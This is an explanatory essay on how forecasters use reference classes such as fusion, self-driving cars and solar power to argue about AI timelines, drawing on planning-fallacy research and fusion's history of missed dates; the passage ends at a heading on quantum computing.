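# Is AI more like fusion or like solar power? Reference classes in the debate over AI timelines

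## What is reference class tennis?

Reference class tennis is a dispute in which each side insists on a different set of past cases as the precedent for a new one, and neither can show that its set is the right one. The debate over when advanced AI will arrive is a long-running example. People who expect a wait of decades often compare AI with nuclear fusion, quantum computing and self-driving cars, which reached their milestones much later than their developers forecast, or have yet to reach them. People who expect advanced AI soon answer with solar power, genome sequencing and the COVID-19 vaccines, which reached their milestones, or fell in cost, much sooner than established forecasters expected. The two groups can be called "fusion-style" and "solar-style" technologies.

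Both sides cite real history, but their lists seem to support opposite forecasts. If AI is like fusion, the dates that AI developers give are too early, perhaps by decades. If it is like solar power, cautious outsiders need to move their dates closer.

### What an AI timeline dates

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, usually given as a probability by a certain date. The level is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Forecasters define AGI differently enough to change the forecast.

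Participants in a 2022 forecasting contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the median forecast among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier prediction contests, was a 1 percent chance by 2030 and a 20.5 percent chance by 2050. The same analysis notes that nobody had yet evaluated superforecasters over so long a span. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted the arrival of something narrower, the "superhuman coder". Assuming no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply chain disruption, they found a substantial chance that it would arrive by 2027. Their group's later model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), gives separate dates for the full automation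 of coding and for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It predicts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did.

These forecasts differ partly because of real disagreement and partly because of how people use the term "AGI". For example, AI could take over all programming and Bostrom might still not call it AGI.

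### The outside view and the inside view

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new case for their outcomes to inform a forecast about it. In reference class forecasting, the forecaster counts how often each outcome occurred in the class and sets aside the details of the new case. This is also called the outside view (LessWrong Wiki, *Outside view*). The inside view is a prediction based on a causal account of the particular case, including what steps remain, who will take them, and what might go wrong.

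The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did much to spread both terms. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes forecasts from the inside view too optimistic. In *McKinsey Quarterly*, Kahneman recalled working on a curriculum with a team and asking a colleague named Seymour how similar teams had fared. Seymour estimated that 40 percent had failed and that completion took seven to ten years. A technology forecaster also needs to estimate both the chance of never finishing and the range of durations. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large construction projects, has promoted reference class forecasting among planners. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg cites the American Planning Association, which in 2005 encouraged its members to use it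 alongside their traditional methods, particularly for non-routine projects.

The best-known evidence for the outside view comes from everyday projects. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Planning Fallacy*, describes two experiments by the psychologist Roger Buehler and colleagues. In one, Christmas shoppers who described in detail where, when and how they would shop expected, on average, to finish more than a week before Christmas. Shoppers who simply named a date expected to finish four days before, on average. Both groups finished three days before. In the other experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students said one day before the deadline, so they already had the information for a nearly perfect forecast but had not used it.

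*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports a survey of 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students finished within their own best estimate. Even when they assumed everything would go as poorly as it possibly could, their predictions averaged only 48.6 days.

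In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment, due in one week or two. Students who only recalled their past assignments before predicting were still too optimistic by about a day. Others had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, then write a plausible story in which this happened. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0 days on average, so they showed no optimistic bias on average. But the typical error for an individual student was close to two days in every group, and these students' predictions were too early about as often as they were too late. A student who had simply predicted their usual finish, about a day before the deadline, would usually have been too pessimistic.

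So even where past cases are plentiful and alike, the outside view does more to correct forecasts on average than to make any single forecast more accurate. It also requires the forecaster to choose the right cases to compare. Buehler and colleagues list "the elusive definition of 'similar' experiences" among the obstacles to learning from the past, since cases sometimes differ too much for any comparison to mean much. The students could choose easily because each was doing the same kind of work under the same kind of deadline as before, but choosing the cases is most of the problem in forecasting AI.

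### Three classes for one event

The phrase "reference class tennis" comes from a 2010 argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning whose members took an early interest in AI. The argument was about the Singularity, in the sense of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself. A user called taw proposed dismissing the idea because it belonged to the reference class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or ...", which taw said had a success rate of zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, replied that taw's scepticism belonged to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he said also had a success rate of zero. He then invited taw to make the next move in the game.

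That February Yudkowsky set out the complaint at length in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), which also discussed the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson favoured the outside view too, but used a different reference class, the rare jumps in the speed of growth. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. Human hunters doubled in number every 230,000 years, and farmers every 860. The industrial economy at first doubled in 58 years and now does so in about 15. Extrapolating from these jumps, Hanson expected the next mode of growth to double the economy every week or two. Taw and Hanson were both taking an outside view of roughly the same event, but Taw's class implies that nothing will happen, while Hanson's implies that the world economy will start to grow hundreds of times faster.

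Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to play, he would put self-improving AI in a class with two other members, the divide between nonlife and life and the divide between evolution's designs and human ones. Anyone who expected business as usual in those cases would have been far too conservative. He didn't present this as the winning class, because he thought any outcome would make one of three classes look wise in retrospect. People would compare a sudden takeoff by a single AI to the origin of life, and a broad economic acceleration to the invention of agriculture. If nothing happened, they would group the prediction with the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes instead of analogies, though he accepted that this yields only weak and vague predictions. He would trust a reference class only where the past cases are as similar to the new case as they are to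 each other.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments for years and that it was unfair to describe him as trying to end the discussion with one projection. He also saw the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum rather than sharply divided. Toward the outside end, people reason from surface features whose value is widely known, while toward the inside end they use more internal abstractions and longer chains of inference. To Hanson, what matters is how well grounded the abstractions are, and he doubted that "intelligence" and "self-improving" were grounded well enough to support Yudkowsky's conclusions. Yudkowsky asked how anyone was supposed to proceed once an opponent declared, in effect, that his own abstractions were closer to the surface and his reference class was therefore better. He suspected that people in such cases first reach a conclusion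 and then search for a class that supports it.

Hanson's complaint about his treatment seems fair, and his growth series is evidence of some kind, but it is very different from the Christmas shopping example. The series has four members spread over more than half a billion years, and the experiments that gave the outside view its reputation do not show how much weight to give such a short series.

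Yudkowsky defined reference class tennis more fully in 2017. In his account, it begins when two parties get stuck, each insisting that its own outside view is the correct one, because their intuitions differ about which similarities are relevant. They then have to use the inside view, since only an account of the causes can separate the similarities that matter from those that do not. The dispute over fusion and solar power fits this definition well, because the two sides can agree on every date and price in the record and still disagree about which technology AI resembles in the ways that matter.

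### Reference class, analogy or trend

Some of the trouble lies in the term "outside view" itself. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, lists what people use the term to mean. The list includes reference class forecasting, but also extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, adjusting for a suspected bias by gut feeling, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appears both on this list and on a matching list for "inside view". Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class at all. He worried that people trust the other methods because of experiments that supported only the use of reference classes. He recommended permanently dropping the phrase and naming the actual method.

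Three of those methods matter for the comparison with fusion and solar power:

- **Reference class forecasting** takes a probability from the frequency of an outcome among many similar cases. It needs a fair number of cases and a close likeness between them.
- **Analogy** works in the same way to a lower standard. The sample can be very small and the likeness loose.
- **Trend extrapolation** extends a measured series, such as a price or a test score, into the future. It needs no other technology for comparison, although the forecaster still has to argue that this series is the one to extend.

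By these definitions, most comparisons of AI to fusion or solar power are analogies. Each side has about three examples from a far larger population of technologies, and chose them knowing how they had turned out. Someone who says that AI will stall as fusion did, or surprise the sceptics as solar panels did, has not counted anything. Plotting AI's own falling costs and extending the line is trend extrapolation, which does not depend on the comparison with solar panels. An analogy can still be useful, for instance by suggesting a cause of delay to look for in AI, but the essay experiments are not evidence that analogies give accurate forecasts.

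Kokotajlo's proposal met objections on LessWrong. One reviewer thought that many of the listed uses were valid, that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" without anyone giving up the words, and that a permanent ban had made some conversations worse. The reviewer thought it would be enough to ask people to be specific. Another commenter agreed that "outside view" had made Hanson's growth series sound stronger than it was, but kept using both "outside view" and "inside view" because they mark a real difference between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder rule "very sensible" but stood by the stronger one, saying that what mattered was how the advice worked in practice and that other people had found it helpful. The milder rule is enough for the debate about timelines. Anyone who appeals to the outside view on AI should be able to say which cases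 they are relying on and how many there are.

### Demonstration, product and mass use

The two lists are also flawed as evidence because they do not measure the same thing. A technology passes at least three kinds of milestone: a demonstration that it works once, a product reliable enough to sell, and mass use, when the technology is cheap and widespread. These can be years or decades apart, and a technology may be late for one and early for another.

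The disappointment over fusion is about demonstrations and a first product, a power plant that delivers electricity to customers. Self-driving cars gave impressive demonstrations long before the public could ride in one, so the missed forecasts were mostly about the product and its spread. Solar cells had worked since the 1950s, but the panels later became cheaper and more common than forecasters expected. Measured from the first practical cell, solar power took more than half a century to supply one percent of the world's electricity, which would make it a slow technology. Genome sequencing is on the fast list largely because its price fell after scientists had read the first human genome. The COVID-19 vaccines are on the list because companies quickly turned existing research into an approved product, and then into billions of doses.

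Forecasts about AI also mix up these milestones. Bostrom could say that AGI exists based on a single system in a laboratory, however much it cost to run. A forecast that AI will do most office work is about mass use, which depends on prices, reliability and employers' habits. Someone who cites fusion to doubt that researchers will soon build AGI may not disagree with someone who cites solar power to predict that AI will spread quickly once it works.

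## What does each side argue from its examples?

The comparison with fusion is often little more than a remark about dates. Chambers (2026), in *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, expects AGI to be like nuclear fusion, always five to ten years off. The argument is that people in a field keep promising success after roughly the same wait, so their latest promise is worth little. But according to the passage Chambers quotes in support, AI timelines have "compressed" as the technology has improved, and leaders of major AI companies now expect AGI within a few years. Those leaders may still be wrong, but a wait that keeps getting shorter doesn't fit the fusion pattern, in which the wait stays the same for decades.

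### Fusion as the better-placed technology

The LessWrong post *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* makes a more careful argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's past promises. It compares commercial fusion and AGI without naming them at first, calling them technologies A and B. In its description, scientists fully understand the physical laws behind A and agree that an existing blueprint will work, and a worldwide consortium has tens of billions of dollars to build it. For B, nobody agrees on the rules that decide whether it will work, most experts think the existing blueprints will fail at any scale, and the largest projects cost tens of millions of dollars. Someone who knew only this would expect A to come first, so the writer concludes that AGI is no closer than fusion and probably much further away. The writer also gave less than even odds that ITER, the international fusion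 reactor project, would produce net energy by its 2035 target.

The argument depends on AI being worse placed than fusion in the ways that matter, not on AI resembling fusion. Most of the replies dispute that AI is worse placed.

One commenter objected that the post compared the whole construction cost of ITER with the cost of training a single AI model. The commenter thought the fair comparison was between ITER and everything that AI researchers spend on chips over a similar period. The post's premise about funding has held up worst, since investors have now put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI.

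The same commenter denied that scientists agree on the blueprint, saying there was no consensus that a tokamak, the doughnut-shaped type of reactor that ITER uses, would ever provide practically useful energy. The writer answered that about 99 percent of people who had studied fusion would think a tokamak could release more energy than it consumes. That answer concerned what a reactor could demonstrate, while the commenter's objection was about whether it could become a practical product.

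Another commenter argued that AI should come before fusion, because fusion experts consistently underestimate how long progress will take, while AI experts consistently overestimate it. The writer replied that people had been predicting machines that think like humans since Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, and had nearly always been too optimistic. Again, the two were partly talking about different things, because the commenter was counting narrow AI systems as well as AGI.

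The writer argued that people understand in detail what a fusion reactor requires and it is still at least 15 years away, whereas AGI has no equivalent of the Standard Model of particle physics. One reply was that we know how hard fusion is, and which approaches have no chance, because we know the physical laws. Nobody can work this out for AGI, so it could turn out to be harder than fusion or much easier. That uncertainty is a reason to spread a forecast over many years, but not to move the whole forecast later. Engineers also built working steam engines about a century before physicists began to explain their efficiency, so a missing theory does not always hold a technology back.

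A good plan also doesn't guarantee a result. One commenter gave the example of the Breitspurbahn, a railway with tracks three metres apart that Hitler planned to run between European cities. Nobody built it, although it needed no dramatic new technology. Moon landings and smartphones did need new technology, and both have happened since.

A last commenter pointed out that fusion itself is easy, since hydrogen bombs do it, and only controlled fusion is hard. AGI might be more like the bomb, with no delicate balance to maintain once it works. The same commenter then supported the opposite conclusion by noting that stars fuse hydrogen without any help, while nobody has observed intelligence anywhere except on Earth. One person produced a plausible comparison for each side in two paragraphs, which is a reason not to give much weight to either.

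### Self-driving cars as the easier problem

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, rely on self-driving cars instead. They set a high bar for transformative AGI, which must be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They multiplied a series of conditional probabilities, including 60 percent for finding the necessary algorithms, 40 percent for getting AI to learn fast enough and 16 percent for running it at under $25 an hour. The product was 0.4 percent. To support the low numbers, they argue that driving is far easier than AGI, yet companies developing self-driving cars have repeatedly missed their target dates despite huge investment. They conclude that twenty years is not long for the harder problem. They acknowledge that experts have also erred the other way, by ruling out things that AI later did.

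In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Sanders gave a reason why the delay might carry over to other work. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and score each game at almost no cost, so more chips mean faster learning. But it can't simulate a street perfectly, so companies have to send out fleets of cars to drive millions of miles and pay people to supervise them. Real collisions are an even more expensive way to learn. Sanders expected the same trouble wherever feedback is slow or costly, and gave the example of teaching children to swim. This explanation makes the comparison much stronger than a list of missed dates, because readers can look for the same cause in other jobs.

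A critic in the same discussion thought that the paper multiplied too many conditions together. Much better algorithms, for example, could make up for expensive computing. The critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of 1 in 2. Sanders answered that the probabilities were conditional, each assuming success at the earlier steps. Conditional probabilities account for steps that affect one another, but they don't address the complaint that some steps may be unnecessary.

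Critics also used driving as evidence against the paper. If driving uses a tenth of the human brain's computing power, the paper's estimates imply that a car would very probably need more than 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, but existing self-driving cars seemed to manage with about 10<sup>14</sup>. Someone who believed the estimates should be shocked that the cars could drive at all. Sanders called this an excellent argument and said that perhaps it should change the estimate, but noted that the cars still struggled with crowded parking lots, unusual signs and heavy snow. The cars arrived later than their makers had promised, but they used far less computing power than the paper's method would suggest.

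The comparison also assumes that driving is the easier task. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made about a dozen even-odds bets that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. In *Self-driving car bets* (2023), he conceded defeat but doubted that driving is an easy problem that AI should solve years before software engineering. Evolution has made humans excellent at seeing and reacting quickly, so tasks that feel easy to us may be at least as hard for a machine as science or engineering. AI researchers knew this idea as Moravec's paradox long before the bets.

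In 2025 some writers on the Effective Altruism Forum made the bolder claim that if AGI were near, self-driving would already be solved. For AGI in Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's sense, this is close to true by definition, because driving is one of the valuable tasks such a system would have to do. The claim is a much weaker objection to a forecast that AI will soon take over programming or research, unless all tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty with driving near the bottom.

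### Reliability and hype

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, drew a milder lesson from self-driving in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said his Tesla looked as if it could do everything but still had a long way to go in reliability, and that language models might be in a similar place. When Patel asked what the reason would be if the models turned out to be an economic disappointment, Sutskever chose reliability, because people would have to keep checking the answers. But he first said he didn't think such a disappointment was likely, so his answer shouldn't be read as a prediction of long timelines.

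Researchers disagree about whether the need for reliability would delay other uses of AI as much as it delayed self-driving cars. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI work from 2017 to 2022, argued in 2025 that serious software has the same problem, since one mistake can leak the personal details of millions of people. Christiano thinks most jobs are different, because a driver makes a long series of snap judgments with no chance to check them, while a software engineer can write tests and think again. Both seem partly right. A software mistake can do as much harm as a crash, but there is usually time to catch it first, so the delay should depend on how well the checking works and how much it costs.

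Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, compared the mood of the AI industry to that of the self-driving industry in 2018. In May of that year, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo, Google's self-driving company, would buy up to 62,000 minivans, and Lee, who covered the technology as a journalist, believed that large-scale commercial use was close. In the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a reader noted that Elon Musk had promised full autonomy within about a year almost every year from 2015 to 2025. The reader suspected that technology executives in general always predict breakthroughs about the same number of years away. The reply was that the more cautious superforecasters had also done badly on AI, in estimates from 2022, before ChatGPT.

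It also matters who was too optimistic about self-driving cars. Christiano remembers most people in the technology industry thinking that even odds were too generous, and the three people he spoke to who worked on self-driving thought his bet was crazy. For advanced AI, by contrast, the researchers he most respected thought his own forecast was too cautious. If his experience was typical, the lesson of self-driving is to distrust headlines and Musk and to listen to the engineers. But it may not have been typical, because he spoke to only three people who worked on self-driving, and the AI researchers he most respected are not a neutral sample.

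### Trends that forecasters flattened

People who expect advanced AI soon tend to start by extrapolating a growth curve. A common objection is that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off. Alexander (2026) agrees in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, but points out that the levelling off need not begin when the forecast is made. Alexander's first example is the United Nations, which repeatedly projected that steadily falling birth rates were about to fall more slowly. In the second, energy forecasters repeatedly projected that solar installations were about to level off, but installations kept growing. The third is a forecast by Wharton business school researchers of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. They also expected a slowdown,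 but the next model released beat their curve.

Alexander concludes that anyone who says AI will stop short of some level has to explain why. They could offer a model of what drives the trend and show where the trend would end. Without such a model, he thinks they should by default expect the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

Alexander chose his three cases as a "Hall Of Fame" of mistakes, so they show that forecasters can predict a plateau too soon, but not how often they do. His essay also includes a trend that did level off. The airspeed record climbed through several generations of engine, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because nobody was willing to pay for anything faster. Alexander thinks a smart engineer and a smart economist could have seen that limit coming. Nobody has identified such a limit for AI, which is a fair reason not to assume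 one but doesn't show that none exists.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar case in *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, citing solar power and the early spread of COVID-19. When the virus had infected only 300 people outside China, experts in the press were warning it was too soon for alarm, while people who extended the curve expected millions of cases. When the post appeared, the length of tasks AI could complete had been doubling every seven months for several years. The blogger calculates that anything doubling twice a year grows about a millionfold in a decade. Doubling every seven months would give about 145,000-fold growth, which is still enough for the argument.

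Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, used the same comparison in a September 2025 essay, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he likened talk of an AI bubble to the way politicians and journalists reacted to the pandemic after its scale was already obvious from the trend. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* calls the habit of underestimating AI's pace "exponential blindness". This habit might explain why people get a curve wrong, but the term describes the sceptics fairly only if the curve continues.

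Sceptics reply that COVID-19 did not keep growing exponentially either. That is true, but the forecasters who raised the alarm would be right as long as it kept growing until it had infected millions, and there were billions of people left to infect. For AI, nobody knows how much further growth is possible. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than it was for the virus, and claims only that nobody should be very confident that growth will stall.

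An older version of the argument uses genome sequencing. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil on biochemists who doubted in 1990 that anyone could transcribe the human genome in fifteen years. Kurzweil thought their mistake was to judge the task by their own current pace. He also answered the point about sigmoids. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he accepted that each technology levels off but held that a steeper successor then takes over, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. The airspeed record shows that such a chain can end. Fisher and Severini also describe how, in the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted that by 2025 at the latest progress would look like "a straight line to infinity".

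The arguments rest mostly on fusion, self-driving cars and solar power, and the other examples mainly make the two lists longer. None of these writers appeals to the COVID-19 vaccines. When they bring up the pandemic, they mean the spread of the disease. Quantum computing doesn't appear in the arguments for long timelines above either.

Another difficulty with comparing AI to solar power is measurement. Solar power can be measured in watts installed and dollars per watt, but *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI capability has no such scale. Calling growth exponential requires a scale with equal steps and a true zero. Two kelvin is twice as hot as one, but two degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one degree, and most AI test scores are more like Celsius. Time horizons are better because hours have a true zero.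 Still, a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable, and nobody has established how many hours would amount to AGI.

### Late dates and flattened trends

The two sides often don't contradict each other. Developers of fusion and self-driving cars named dates that were too early, while solar forecasters assumed too early that a measured trend would slow. People can make both mistakes about the same field at the same time. *The AI Progress Paradox* describes self-driving cars as far behind schedule "despite astounding progress", including millions of miles driven with nobody at the wheel.

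The conflict begins when a forecaster uses a trend to predict a date. To get from "time horizons keep doubling" to "AGI by 2030", the forecaster has to assume that a model with a certain time horizon would be AGI, or would soon lead to it. The record of self-driving cars is directly relevant to that assumption, because Christiano found the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" to be much bigger than academic test scores had suggested. Sceptics also need a further argument, because even if developers' dates are usually too early, it doesn't follow that the measured trends are about to flatten. If a trend continues for long enough, AI could still pass the milestone a few years late.

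Fisher and Severini see the whole dispute as more a philosophical disagreement about the history of technology than a technical one about AI. That fits the arguments from Babbage and Henry Adams. It fits less well with questions that evidence could settle, such as how costly feedback is in most jobs or how easily people can catch an AI's mistakes.

A forecaster can also accept both lessons. After losing his bets, Christiano decided to trust sceptical starting assumptions more, but he called this a small change because his mistakes about AI over those seven years had gone in both directions about equally often. He still saw a roughly 30 percent chance that by July 2033 there would be AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert.

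## Why did fusion, quantum computing and self-driving cars run late?

Of the three technologies, only fusion has missed its dates by decades. Self-driving cars were several years late and now carry paying passengers. Quantum computing companies have missed some of their dates and met others, and the target dates in the most important forecasts about quantum computing have not yet arrived. The causes of delay also differ, so anyone who compares AI to these technologies needs to say which kind of delay they expect.

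### Fusion's moving date

A fusion reactor heats light atomic nuclei until they join and release energy. The US government began funding fusion research in 1951, and forecasts of a power plant soon followed. In 1968 the researcher David Rose told *Science News* that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that. When Temming revisited the forecast half a century later in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, optimists expected the first plants no sooner than 2040.

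Most of the later forecasts in the table come from two histories, the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* (2026) and Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004).

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone and date | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | David Rose | Power on the grid, 1993 to 2003 | 25 to 35 |
| 1971 | Richard Post, physicist | Economically viable power by 1990 | 19 |
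| 1976 | US government plan, "aggressive" budget | Demonstration plant in 1998 | 22 |
| 1980 | Act of Congress | Demonstration plant around 2000 | 20 |
| 1990 | US advisory panel | Demonstration plant in 2025 | 35 |
| 2020 | US advisory committee | Economically viable power by the mid-2040s | about 25 |
| 2025 | Most fusion companies in an industry survey | Commercially viable plant by 2035 | 10 or less |

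The first five dates have passed without a plant of either kind. According to an old joke, fusion is 30 years away and always will be. *Fusion power's future* (Turchi, 2022) offers a harsher version, drawn from 60 years in the field, in which the reactor was 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, 20 years away when the research was 20 years old, and so on. In this version the expected date slips by two years for every year that passes, compared with one year in the joke.

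With 1951 as the starting year, Turchi's rule fits the forecasts of 1971, 1976 and 1990 to within about four years. It fails badly for the last two forecasts, which predicted waits of 25 and then 10 years when the programme was about 70 years old. The expected wait for fusion has been shrinking, at least among companies that need to raise money. This complicates the argument that AI can't be like fusion because the expected wait for AI keeps shrinking.

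Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, take a larger collection of forecasts, made between 1986 and 2025, and plot the year each was made against the year it gave for success. The gap between the two years has to close by the time fusion arrives. From the trend, the two physicists conclude that a conventional magnetic reactor won't be available in the foreseeable future. Their plot separates demonstration plants from commercial ones but doesn't show which forecasts depended on a budget. They also favour smaller rivals to ITER and say they would be surprised if none of these was running before 2039, which is itself a forecast about 13 years ahead.

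### The 1976 plan and its budgets

Many fusion researchers blame the failed forecasts on too little funding. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan calls the funding "sub-critical" and says that US research stagnated for twenty years after oil prices fell in the 1980s. The best evidence is the Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which gave a different date for each level of spending.

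The plan set out five "Logics". Under Logic V, which would meet every reasonable request for money and staff at once, a demonstration plant might run in about 1990. The projected date was 1993 under Logic IV, 1998 under Logic III and about 2005 under Logic II. Logic I kept research going at some arbitrary level, and the planners warned that a practical fusion system "might never be built" that way. Going faster did not necessarily cost more overall, because a shorter programme has fewer years of running costs. In 1978 dollars, Logic II came to $16.2 billion, Logic III to $15.5 billion and Logic IV to $14.8 billion. Only Logic V cost more, at $20.1 billion.

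Congress wrote the goal into law in 1980, but the energy crisis was ending and, as Dean recounts, the government never carried out the law's provisions. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, lists what Congress provided each year. The budgets from 1978 to 1998 add up to about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, which is 29 percent of what Logic III required and well under half of what the slower Logic II required over the same years. In 1978 the programme received about four fifths of what Logic III required for that year, but by 1998 it received only about 15 percent.

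The planners correctly predicted what would happen without the money, so it is wrong to count 1998 as a failed prediction. But this doesn't show that Logic III would have produced a plant in 1998 if Congress had funded it. Even with that budget, the plan's pessimistic case put the first plant in 2005. In 1979 the congressional audit office, GAO, warned that fusion was still in basic research and that it was premature to assume anyone had identified all the problems. Dean, who chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, argues that a reactor proposed around 1990 would probably have achieved ignition by 2004 if the government had built it, but nobody can test this claim.

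The parts of fusion research that did get their money provide a better test. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a multi-billion-dollar laser laboratory in California, belongs to the US nuclear weapons programme, which protected it from the cuts to energy research. When Dean wrote in 2004, NIF was aiming to reach ignition around 2010, meaning that fusion would release more energy than the lasers delivered. It succeeded in December 2022.

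ITER has been slow as well, although seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, are paying for it. The first plan was to finish construction in 2016 and begin experiments in 2020, at a cost of $10 billion. The Congressional Research Service reports that the partners have since added $10.4 billion to the expected cost. First operation has slipped to 2034. ITER (2024) notes that the 2025 date in the previous plan was only for a brief machine test, and that the new plan starts with a more complete reactor. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the step that matters most for power, slipped from 2035 to 2039, and ITER will not produce electricity even then.

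These cases suggest that more money would have brought fusion closer, but probably wouldn't have delivered it by the planned dates. Turchi's explanation is that fusion experiments are too large and expensive for engineers to build one, learn from it and quickly build the next. People used to make the same 30-year joke about electric rocket engines, but those allowed frequent, quick trials, and hundreds of spacecraft now use them. This explanation overlaps with the funding one, since a bigger budget pays for more trials. But if Turchi is right, a smaller, cheaper machine would help more than a larger budget for another giant one.

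### What fusion has achieved

Fusion has made a great deal of technical progress despite the missed dates. Researchers measure this progress with the triple product, which is the density of the hot fuel multiplied by its temperature and its confinement time, roughly how long it holds its heat. At working temperatures, fusion power rises roughly with the square of the density and the square of the temperature. Heat escapes in proportion to density times temperature, divided by confinement time. The reaction can therefore keep itself hot once the triple product passes a fixed threshold.

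Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, record the triple product across experiments and plot scientific gain by date. Scientific gain is fusion energy divided by the energy that goes into heating the fuel, so a gain of one is break-even.

The fusion power of magnetic machines grew almost a trillionfold in the 30 years before 2000, according to Rowberg. But no magnetic machine has beaten the gain of 0.63 that the Joint European Torus (JET) in England reached in 1997, and an operating reactor needs a gain above 10. So a steep trend can stall before it delivers a product. Continuing this one required a much larger machine, ITER, which is still under construction.

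NIF's gain in 2022 was above one, but the reaction lasted less than a nanosecond, and that figure excludes the energy needed to run the lasers. John Holdren, a plasma physicist who was President Obama's science adviser, assesses what a whole power plant would need in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026). NIF's best shot, in April 2025, would have returned about one eightieth of the electricity it used. NIF can fire two shots on a good day, while a power plant would need about ten a second, more than 400,000 times as many. Each fuel pellet cost about $10,000 when Holdren last checked, and would have to cost a few cents. JET's best recent run would have returned about 7 megawatts of electricity for the 500 it drew.

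A plant would also have to withstand the reaction's neutrons, which carry off 80 percent of the energy, weaken most structural materials and make most metals radioactive. It would need those same neutrons to make new tritium from lithium, because tritium hardly exists in nature. Rafelski and Steinmetz estimate that a one-gigawatt plant would burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year, while the laboratories they list hold between 40 and 90 grams each. Holdren thinks the problems beyond break-even are not much easier than break-even itself, and would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050. He says he has not followed the field closely since 2017, but neutron damage and the tritium shortage are old problems that newer magnets don't solve.

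Private companies are more hopeful, though they have already missed dates too. In 2014 Lockheed Martin spoke of a prototype within five years, but it never appeared. Helion planned to show net electricity in 2024. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, founded by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first expected its SPARC tokamak to reach net energy in 2025, but its chief executive has since given Congress a date of 2027. Writing on Commonwealth's own site, Shankland (2026) reports in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only NIF had achieved net fusion energy as of August 2026, and expects SPARC to be next.

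The company has also agreed to sell Google power from a later 400-megawatt plant in Virginia. It raised another $1 billion in August, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). In the industry's 2025 survey, companies reported nearly $9 billion of private investment since 2021. With this much funding, a lack of money will be a less convincing explanation if these dates slip too.

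### Is quantum computing late?

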